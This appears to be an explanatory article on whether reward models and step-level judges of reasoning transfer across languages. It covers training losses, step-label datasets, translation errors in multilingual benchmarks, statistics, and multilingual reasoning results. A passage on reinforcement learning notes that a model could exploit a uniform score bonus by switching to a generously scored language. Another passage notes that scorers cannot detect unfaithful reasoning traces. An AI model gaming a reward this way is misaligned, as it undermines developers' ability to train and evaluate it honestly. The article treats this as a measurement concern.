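# Whether reward models and judgments of reasoning quality transfer across languages

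## Reward models, step labels and what transfer between languages means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers of large language models (systems that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) use these scores to train their models, choose among candidate answers and hold back bad ones. Most of the human judgments behind the scores are in English, but people apply reward models to text in dozens of languages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that made training with reward models widely known, reports that its dataset was over 96% English, and *mR3* (2025) still describes research on multilingual reward models as "highly limited".

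Much of the text these scorers now judge is reasoning. A language model usually does better on a multi-step problem if it writes out the steps before it answers. The text of those steps is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may be four lines long for a school sum and many pages long for a competition problem. It lets a scorer judge the steps as well as the answer, which matters because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong step.

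### How a scorer learns

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons. A labeller reads one prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one. Call the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a single number, and write that number as $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable weights. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, then ties scores to choices:

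$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

On the left is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

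$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower. In the OpenAI work, the labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

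The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing. Because the loss never compares responses to different prompts, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a scorer gave every Swahili response 3 points more than its exact English translation. Comparisons within each language would come out as before, and the loss would not change. Pairwise training therefore does not determine the level of the scores in each language.

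An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and it needs no comparisons. It learns from solutions that carry a label $z$, equal to 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Write $p_\theta(x, s)$ for the model's estimate of the probability that solution $s$ to problem $x$ is correct. The loss is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome}} = -\big[z \log p_\theta(x, s) + (1 - z)\log(1 - p_\theta(x, s))\big]$$

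Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each solution. For a correct solution, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare the final answer with a key. However, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that the program also passes solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

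A process reward model scores each step. Split the solution into steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$, and let the step label $z_i$ be 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Let $p_i$ be the model's estimate that step $i$ is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. The loss adds up the cross-entropies of the steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{process}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big]$$

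Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's $K$ step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take the lowest, and Weixuan Wang, Minghao Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, take the average. In English the choice seems to matter little, since Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. They add that the product slightly penalises solutions with more steps. This could matter more where models divide their work into steps differently across languages.

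The cross-entropy losses set an absolute scale for the solutions in the training data, so a score of 0.8 ought to mean "correct four times in five" for solutions like those. If the training solutions are all in English, the losses do not determine what 0.8 should mean in Swahili.

An LLM judge is a general language model with no special training for scoring. A prompt asks it to grade a response, say from 1 to 5, or to pick the better of two. LLM judges and reward models have become less distinct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of "generative" process reward models that write a critique of a step and then score it.

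### Where step labels come from

A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but there is no such key for the reasoning steps. Two English datasets provided the early solutions to this problem, and researchers still use both in work on other languages.

To make PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and hired people to label the steps. The labellers marked a step "positive" if it was correct and moved the solution forward, "neutral" if it was acceptable but made no progress, and "negative" otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route. For nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step, so the dataset has few labels for steps after a first mistake. The training set contains about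 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Candidate labellers for PRM800K had to mark 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them before they could start. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their current best reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because they thought a reward model would learn little from obvious mistakes. Only about 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a correct answer, though 73% of the individual steps are correct. A reward model that learns from PRM800K is therefore trained on plausible mistakes that one model made in English.

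Math-Shepherd labels the steps of a solution without human markers. Peiyi Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, a second language model, the completer, takes the solution up to step $i$ and finishes it $N$ times. The "soft" label is the fraction of the $N$ attempts that reach the correct answer. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one attempt does and 0 otherwise. If three of eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues used $N = 8$ to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems (grade-school arithmetic) and 270,000 to MATH problems.

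The researchers marked 160 steps by hand, and the hard labels agreed with them 86% of the time at $N = 4$. Agreement fell as $N$ grew, because with enough attempts the completer sometimes reaches the right answer by luck after a bad step. Larger completers gave better labels. A Math-Shepherd label therefore depends on the completer as well as the step, since it records whether that particular model could reach the right answer from there. If the procedure were rerun in a language the completer handles badly, it would probably mark some good steps as failures.

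Later methods try to work with even less supervision. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to write a verdict on each step and on the whole solution. It rewards the judge only for the overall verdict but still uses the step verdicts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human marking as the field's central challenge, even before labels are needed in more than one language. The cheapest way to get step labels in a second language is to translate the English ones. Weixuan Wang and colleagues did this with PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, using machine translation into six languages.

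### What people do with the scores

Best-of-N selection is the simplest use. A model writes $N$ solutions to the same problem, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change. Researchers like to test scorers this way because a better scorer picks a correct solution more often and little else affects the result. The 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues report is a best-of-1,860 figure. Best-of-N only requires the scorer to rank the answers to one question correctly, so a scorer that rated all Swahili solutions too high by the same amount would do no harm if all $N$ solutions were in Swahili.

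In reinforcement learning the scores change the model. It writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that high-scoring ones become more likely. In the form that Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, give, training maximises the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gave before training began, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drifting away from the starting point counts. A constant added to every score for a prompt again makes no difference to the best policy. A stretched scale does: doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. And the constant stops being harmless once the model can choose which language to write in, because it then becomes a bonus for writing in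 the generously scored one. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, warn of exactly this.

A process reward model can reward each step of a solution. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used step-by-step rewards to raise one 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewarding only the whole solution gave 81.8%.

Filtering by threshold depends most on the scale of the scores. An operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and every response that scores above it is added to a training set or shown to a user. The acceptance rate is the share of responses that pass. Because responses are not compared with each other, only the absolute value of each score matters, so a uniform bonus for one language makes the filter laxer for that language.

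### Three languages, not one

The "language" of a test can refer to at least three things, and all three can differ. The prompt language is the language of the question, and the reasoning language is the language of the trace. The third is the language of the scorer's training data. Wu and colleagues call this the source language, and they use "target language" for the language of the model that the scorer helps to train.

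The language of the question and the language of the reasoning differ more often than one might expect. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model competition questions in French and told it to reason in French. A language detector classed about 97% of the traces as English. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy depends jointly on the prompt language, the reasoning language and the trace itself. Someone who runs an English-trained scorer on answers to French questions and reports that it works in French may have tested it mostly on English text.

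High-resource languages have plenty of text available for training models, while low-resource languages have little. A language is seen if it was in the training data of the scorer or model under test, and unseen otherwise. For Weixuan Wang and colleagues, Swahili is seen because they translated training data into it, while Telugu is unseen. "Unseen" refers only to the data used to train the scorer to judge, and the underlying language model has often already been trained on a fair amount of text in the language. That earlier training is what makes transfer plausible, since Wu and colleagues assume that a good English response is still good in Spanish translation, and that a scorer can recognise it as long as it understands both languages. Researchers usually check for transfer with parallel items, which are test items with the same content in several languages.

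### Five claims under one word

When someone says that a scorer "transfers" to Swahili, they could mean any of five things.

When researchers say a reward model transfers to another language, they most often mean that it ranks answers correctly in that language. They measure this with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this accuracy for English-trained reward models in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese.

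They could also mean that a given score indicates the same quality in both languages. Good ranking is not evidence of this. Zhou and colleagues found scorers with high pairwise accuracy whose acceptance rates differed widely between languages. Conversely, randomly shuffling a scorer's scores among the Swahili responses would leave its acceptance rate there unchanged but make its ranking random.

Saying that a process reward model can find the wrong step is a stronger claim than saying it can rank solutions. A scorer can prefer the better of two solutions because the final answer looks right, without identifying where the other one went wrong. ProcessBench tests for this ability using traces labeled with the first erroneous step, or as having none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the benchmark combines the accuracy $a$ on traces with an error and the accuracy $b$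 on traces without one as $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$. This keeps a scorer from doing well by passing every trace, since it would have $b = 100\%$ but $a = 0$, giving an $F_1$ of 0.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written trace reflects what produced the answer. None of the losses above includes a term for it. A scorer evaluates only the text, and every line of a trace can be correct even if the model reached the answer in some other way, so even a flawless step judge could reward an unfaithful trace. A claim that a trace is faithful is a claim about the model that wrote it, so scoring the trace cannot replace tests that intervene on the model or the trace.

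The last claim is that safety behaviour transfers between languages. For example, a model that learned from English rewards to refuse a dangerous request would also refuse it in Swahili. This claim, too, is about the trained model. It could be false even if the scorer ranked Swahili refusals perfectly, if training included no Swahili prompts and the refusals learned in English did not carry over.

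### An invented example

This example and its scores are made up. Asha has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 8 pencils and shares the rest equally among 4 children. How many does each child get? A process reward model trained on English step labels scores a correct trace and a flawed one, each in both English and Swahili. The flawed trace has $36 - 8 = 24$ at step 2, which leads to an answer of 6.

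| Step | English | Swahili | Correct trace, English | Correct trace, Swahili | Flawed trace, English | Flawed trace, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. | Masanduku matatu yana penseli 3 × 12 = 36. | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | After she gives away 8, 36 − 8 = 28 remain. | Baada ya kutoa 8, zinabaki 36 − 8 = 28. | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Among 4 children, that is 28 ÷ 4 = 7. | Kwa watoto 4, ni 28 ÷ 4 = 7. | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
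| 4 | Each child gets 7 pencils. | Kila mtoto anapata penseli 7. | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score | | | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Multiplying the odds $p/(1-p)$ of each English score by four gives the Swahili score. This raises every score without changing their order. If the score of a trace is its lowest step score, the correct solution scores higher than the flawed one in both English (0.65 to 0.35) and Swahili (0.88 to 0.68). Pairwise accuracy is therefore 100% in both languages, and best-of-2 within either language returns the right answer.

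With a threshold of 0.60, only the correct trace passes in English, but both traces pass in Swahili. The acceptance rate for the same two pieces of arithmetic is therefore 50% in English and 100% in Swahili. A rule that flags the first step below 0.50 catches step 2 in English but nothing in Swahili, so $F_1$ for error-finding drops from 100% to 0, even though step 2 still has the lowest score in the flawed Swahili trace.

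Best-of-N also fails when the candidates are in different languages, which can happen when a model does not keep to the language of the question. If the candidates are the correct English trace, which scores 0.65, and the flawed Swahili trace, which scores 0.68, best-of-N selects the Swahili trace and returns the wrong number of pencils.

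## Building test questions that are the same in every language

Suppose a scorer picks the better solution 90% of the time in English and 80% in Swahili. The scorer may be worse at Swahili, or the Swahili questions may be vaguer, harder or wrong. Parallel questions rule out the second explanation only if every version poses the same problem.

Researchers usually pay human translators to put the same questions into each language. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced the best-known set, MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which contains the first 250 test problems of GSM8K in English and ten other languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. The translators were native speakers with at least two years of professional experience, and they signed a declaration that they would not use machine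 translation. The translation vendor compared their work with the output of popular translation engines and had another translator review a random subset.

Machine translation costs far less, so testers use it for larger or harder sets. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini translations of questions from AIME, an American high-school competition. Testers then have to check the translations, and they could use another language model to do it. Low-resource languages need this checking most, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) warns that LLM judges are unreliable auditors of translations into these languages unless the prompt includes worked examples.

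Questions written natively avoid translation errors and sound like the language people use, but they are hard to compare across languages. INCLUDE, a multiple-choice benchmark of regional knowledge, uses native questions. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) points out that INCLUDE may test German on driving-licence questions and French on something else. A lower French score could then be due only to a harder topic. One compromise is to write half the items in English and half in the other language, then translate each half into the other language. If the gap between the languages changes with the direction of translation, the translation is probably contributing to it.

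### How a translation error passes for a reasoning failure

Many errors got into MGSM despite its precautions. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on MGSM and found that they scored lower in nearly every other language than in English. French was among the worst, which is odd for a high-resource language. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

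The researchers read the questions and found that some translations had different answers from the English originals. One English problem asks how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts, and the German version asks how many are. In another, "5 less" became "5 times less". In both cases, a model that solves the German question correctly is marked wrong, because the answer key was written for the English question.

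Part of the gap had nothing to do with the questions. The program that extracted the final number assumed English formatting, so it misread a French "2.000" (two thousand). The researchers corrected the questions and the number extraction separately, which shows how much each contributed to GPT-5's French accuracy:

| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original number extraction | 80.0% | 88.0% |
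| Improved number extraction | 90.0% | 98.4% |

With both corrections, the gap between French and English shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, without any change to the model. Number extraction mattered even more in Bengali, where some models wrote their answers in Bengali numerals. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the program could read those numerals, without any changes to the questions.

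The corrected set is called MGSM-Rev2. Peter and colleagues identified bad questions by looking for translations that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated these and checked that the facts were unchanged, and then the models answered them again. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the original question. They also changed 22 of the English questions, including one whose stated answer did not follow from its text.

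Ki and colleagues report changes to 15.8% of questions on average, and *AdaMame* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in several languages, reports changes to between 22 and 52 of 250 questions, depending on the language. These figures overstate the rate of mistranslation because most of the edits made a question clearer, and fewer corrected wrong values.

Rewriting a question until strong models can solve it biases their scores towards 100%. It could also remove a correct question that the models had trouble understanding in Telugu. So the near-perfect scores of the strongest models on MGSM-Rev2 are weak evidence that they have no language gap. The method can also miss a translation error if models solve the question anyway. One German question said Thursday where the English said Tuesday, but most models still gave the intended answer, and only a human reader noticed the error.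 Some gaps remain even after both corrections, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scoring 81.2% in Swahili against 99.6% in English.

### Automatic scores for translation quality

Paying people to read every item in ten languages is expensive, so testers often use a quality-estimation model such as COMET-QE, which takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts how a human would rate the translation. The model doesn't need a reference translation. This is useful because testers who had a trusted reference could use it as the test item.

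Ki and colleagues scored translated maths questions this way and found that models answered higher-scoring questions correctly more often. This is consistent with bad translations causing wrong answers, but long, convoluted questions may also be harder both to translate and to solve.

A score of 0.8 can mean different quality in different languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) showed this by building translations of known quality. It took trusted translations from English into nine languages, used GPT-4o to insert serious errors, kept the errors that native speakers confirmed, and combined them into sentences with one to five errors each. With an ideal metric, sentences with the same number of errors would get the same average score in every language. For the 2022 version of CometKiwi, a reference-free metric in the COMET family, the standard deviation across languages was 2% to 4% of the mean. For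 the 2023 version, it rose from 6% with one error to 19% with five.

Writing systems seem to be part of the cause. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, give an English sentence with two translations that human raters judged free of errors. COMET scored the Malayalam translation 95.6 out of 100 and the Hindi one 33.0. This pair is extreme, since the averages for the five Indian languages they tested ranged only from 71.8 to 85.7. The version of COMET they tested uses reference translations, but CometKiwi tokenizes text the same way and may well have the same problem.

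A single cut-off for all languages would therefore discard good Hindi items and keep bad Malayalam ones. *XQ-MEval* instead proposes converting each score $s$ to $(s - \mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell$, where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation for language $\ell$. These two numbers should come from translations of known quality. If the tester calculates them from the test set itself, a language with uniformly poor translations will look normal. Even a well-calibrated score can miss a dropped "not", a one-word error that changes the correct answer. The scores are best used to decide which items a bilingual person should read first.

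### Round-trip translation and the language of the trace

Another way to check a translated item is to translate it back into English and compare it with the original, which doesn't require a reader of the target language. In a benchmark built on this idea, Skorobogat and colleagues translated 200 English texts through each of eight chains of four languages and back into English, and an LLM judge compared the results with the originals. The judge started from 100 and took off 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one. The pass mark was 80.

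The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0% of the time on chains of high-resource languages and 59.2% on the two low-resource chains, where the next best model passed 32.0%. Errors accumulate over five translations, so these figures are weak evidence about a single translation into Swahili, but they are a reason to distrust unchecked machine translation into such low-resource languages. A flawed translation can also pass a round-trip check, because awkward or over-formal wording can disappear in the translation back. However, the researchers found that strong models told to translate faithfully tend to keep awkward wording instead of fixing it.

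Their larger argument concerns what popular multilingual benchmarks measure. They ranked models from three families, each with and without extended reasoning, on several tests and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. MT-AIME24, a translated maths competition, correlated at 0.94 with an English maths competition and at −0.09 with user votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. INCLUDE correlated at 0.83 with an English knowledge test and at −0.26 with the votes. A simpler round-trip test through one language at a time correlated at 0.94 with the votes.

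The researchers sorted one model's mistakes by hand and found that most came from bad reasoning or a missing fact rather than from misunderstanding the question. They conclude that these benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning and factual recall, not proficiency in the language. Six model configurations are very few for a correlation, as they acknowledge, and all six were strong models. Understanding the question could matter much more for a weaker model, or in a language the model handles poorly.

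On both benchmarks, the models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasoned in the question's language every time on INCLUDE and mostly in English on the maths problems, while MiMo-V2-Flash used the question's language 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the language. This is the most important result for anyone testing a scorer, because they cannot assume which language the reasoning traces are in, even when a familiar model produced them.

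The remedy is to remove formulas such as "36 − 8 = 28", which belong to no language, and then run a language detector on every trace. *AdaMame* checks first for whole lines in the wrong language and then, in the traces that pass, for stray words. The results should be reported separately for each combination of prompt language and reasoning language, with the number of traces in each. Discarding the English traces would be a mistake if the model switches to English mainly on hard questions, because the remaining Swahili traces would come disproportionately from easy ones.

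### Why a label may not survive translation

Translating labelled steps to test a step judge adds another risk, because each label describes the English step and may not fit the translation. A wrong step often doesn't make sense, and translators, human or machine, tend to produce sentences that do, so they may correct the error. Pairs of better and worse responses, like those in the reward-model benchmarks M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, carry a similar risk when translated.

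Here is an invented example. A class has 30 children, and 12 of them sing in the choir. How many do not?

| English step | English label | German translation | Correct label for the German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of the 30 children are not in the choir. | 0 | 12 der 30 Kinder sind im Chor. | 1 |
| 30 − 12 = 18, so 18 children are not in the choir. | 1 | 30 − 12 = 18, also sind 18 Kinder im Chor. | 0 |

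The German translation drops "not" from both steps. The first step is now correct because it matches the question, but the second is now wrong. The numbers are all the same, so a program that checks the final answer does not detect the change. A scorer that judged both German steps correctly would get 0% against the inherited labels.

A few flipped labels are enough to imitate a failure of transfer. If a scorer's true accuracy is $a$, and translation flips a share $e$ of the labels independently of the scorer's mistakes, its measured accuracy is

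$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $e = 0.05$, this comes to 0.86, so a scorer that is equally good in both languages appears 4 points worse in translation. To estimate $e$, the tester can have bilingual markers label a random sample of the translated steps without seeing the English labels, then review every disagreement.

### How many items are enough

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so any accuracy measured on it is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for $n$ independent right-or-wrong items with accuracy $p$:

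$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}} \approx 0.025$$

With 250 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 85%.

Parallel items allow a sharper comparison between two languages, because each question serves as its own control. Suppose a scorer is right on 210 of 250 items in English (84%) and on 200 in Swahili (80%). Treating these as two separate samples gives a difference of 4 points with a standard error of 3.4, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the tester lines the items up and finds $b = 14$ that the scorer gets right only in English and $c = 4$ that it gets right only in Swahili. The paired standard error is

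$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{18 - 0.4}}{250} \approx 0.017$$

The interval for the difference is now 0.7 to 7.3 points, which excludes zero. Items with the same result in both languages add nothing to the difference, so a test can detect a smaller gap when more items have matching results.

The same agreement makes an average over languages less certain than it looks. MGSM's 2,500 translated questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a problem that is hard in German is probably hard in Thai. On real model results, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when grouping the versions of each problem. By that measure, the 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. Several solutions to one problem, or several steps of one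 solution, need to be grouped in the same way.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A simple safeguard is to resample whole problems, with all their translations, when computing confidence intervals. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired and grouped data.

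None of these formulas accounts for bad translations. Correcting the French questions in MGSM raised GPT-5's score by about 8 points, more than three times the standard error in the example above. A larger set with the same rate of mistranslation would have reduced the standard error but left the score just as biased.

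## How well models reason outside English

A scorer can only choose among the solutions a model generates. If nearly every Swahili trace is wrong, a scorer that rates them all low looks accurate, and best-of-N fails because there is no correct solution to pick. Testers should therefore measure how well the model reasons in a language before testing a scorer in it. The most useful experiments change either the prompt language or the reasoning language and hold the other fixed.

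### Setting the reasoning language

Qi and colleagues told models to reason in each of 11 languages and counted how often the reasoning trace was in the requested language. Compliance was good on easy questions and poor on hard ones, and the models did not always fall back on English. When one model was told to reason in Japanese about a Japanese competition question, it wrote Chinese about 80% of the time. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that models that start in the right language frequently switch to English partway through a trace, which a check of the opening lines would miss.

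A prefix works better. The tester writes the first words of the trace in the target language, and the model continues. Qi and colleagues used translations of "By request, I will start thinking in [language]". The table gives their results for two 32-billion-parameter models, averaged over the 11 languages. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Right language, instruction | Accuracy, instruction | Right language, prefix | Accuracy, prefix |
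|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, AIME | 46.3% | 25.5% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, GPQA | 42.3% | 40.3% | 96.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, MGSM | 94.0% | 70.2% | 98.8% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9% | 44.8% | 95.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8% | 53.6% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1% | 75.4% | 98.6% | 71.9% |

The prefix lowered scores by 7 to 15 points on the hard tests and by little or nothing on MGSM. Mistranslated questions cannot explain the drop, because the models answered the same questions both times.

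The third method is training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on as few as 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in that language more often, but its accuracy still fell. Developers can also use reinforcement learning with an added reward for reasoning in the right language, as the Apple study below does.

Yong and colleagues also found in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) that models answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English. Letting models trained on English reasoning traces reason for longer improved their maths in high-resource languages but not in low-resource ones.

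### Long traces in 2025

Early work on short reasoning traces attributed most of the performance gap between languages to models misunderstanding the questions, but traces of thousands of words seem to behave differently. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) asked four DeepSeek models questions in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. The models ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and had all learned from the same 800,000 reasoning traces.

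When reasoning in English, the larger models scored nearly as well on AIME questions in high-resource and most mid-resource languages as on the English versions. Reasoning in the language of the question instead cut the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 28.8% on average, and in every language that model scored no higher than the 7-billion-parameter model did working entirely in English. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every model size.

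How well a model reasoned outside English depended heavily on its training data. Barua and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same 20,000 English traces and tested them on MATH problems. Qwen3-8B-Base, originally trained on text in 119 languages, solved 94.4% of French problems when it reasoned in English and 89.2% when it reasoned in French. For Swahili, the two figures were 71.4% and 21.2%. Extra training on mathematical text lowered the accuracy of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 67.2% to 21.2% when it reasoned in French and from 76.2% to 39.8% when it reasoned in Chinese, even though some of the extra text was in Chinese.

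All the fine-tuning traces were in English, so these models had not been trained on long reasoning in any other language. A small set of traces in the target language helped where the model was weakest. When Barua and colleagues replaced the 20,000 English traces with 1,000 machine-translated into Telugu, accuracy on Telugu AIME questions rose from 3.3% to 15.3%, or from two questions in 60 to about nine. In French, the larger English set remained slightly better. Training on translated traces also generally gave higher accuracy than training on traces that a stronger model had written directly in the target language. The difference in Chinese averaged 24.2 points over three tests, but in Marathi the directly written traces did better.

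The kinds of mistakes also varied with the language of reasoning. An LLM judge sorted the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter model, and native speakers checked the results. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its failures came from faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% from broken output, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the language of the question, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%. A step judge trained on PRM800K, where most mistakes are plausible and in English, may have had very few examples of broken output.

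All of these results come from open models released by 2025, so they may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, August 2026), an Apple study, tested whether models would lose less performance when reasoning in another language if they were properly trained to do it. The researchers trained nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM families. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They trained each model separately on each of the eleven MGSM languages, including English, and once more on all eleven together.

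The questions came from the Multilingual Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles from templates in 14 languages. Its tasks include arithmetic, mazes, small sudokus and logic puzzles. It generates each question on demand, so it can match the difficulty to the model. A task became harder when the model got more than 70% of its last 32 attempts right, and could become easier when it got fewer than 10% right. A translated English dataset cannot adjust this way, and questions at the right level for a model in English may be too hard for it in Telugu. The researchers trained on 62 tasks and kept 30 for testing.

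Write $c$ for 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, $f$ for 1 if the response follows the requested format, and $\ell$ for 1 if the trace is in the rewarded language. The reward was then

$$R = c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} f + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell\right)$$

One version of the training favored reasoning traces in English, and the other favored traces in the language of the question. A correct, well-formatted answer received a reward of 2 if its trace was in the favored language and 1.5 if it was not. A wrong answer received 0 regardless of language.

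This formula does not score the reasoning steps, so the results show how often the models answered correctly but not whether their reasoning was sound. Dobler and colleagues used no learned reward model, which would have added its own errors to the results below.

On questions in their training languages, models given a bonus for reasoning in English did so 90.7% of the time, and models given a bonus for reasoning in the question's language did so 94.9% of the time. The second group was less predictable on questions in other languages. Those trained on a single language reasoned in that language in 51.0% of their traces, in the question's language in 35.0% and in English in 9.0%.

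On the languages used in training, reasoning in English still gave better answers, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These gaps are far smaller than the ones Qi and colleagues measured with a prefix, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from too little training in reasoning outside English.

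The small loss was measured only in models that could already reason a little in the native language. A bonus can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs, so the researchers tried the native-language bonus only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were already in that language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already been through post-training, only Chinese met this condition. The averages cover five of the nine models and leave out eight training runs in which one of the two bonuses failed to control the language. Including those runs shrinks the overall advantage from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

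### What carried over between languages

Dobler and colleagues then tested every trained model in every language. The table shows some of the results as average gains, in percentage points, over the nine untrained models on new questions from the 62 task types used in training. All the trained models in the table had the English-reasoning bonus.

| Training language | Tested in English | French | Spanish | Telugu | Swahili |
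|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
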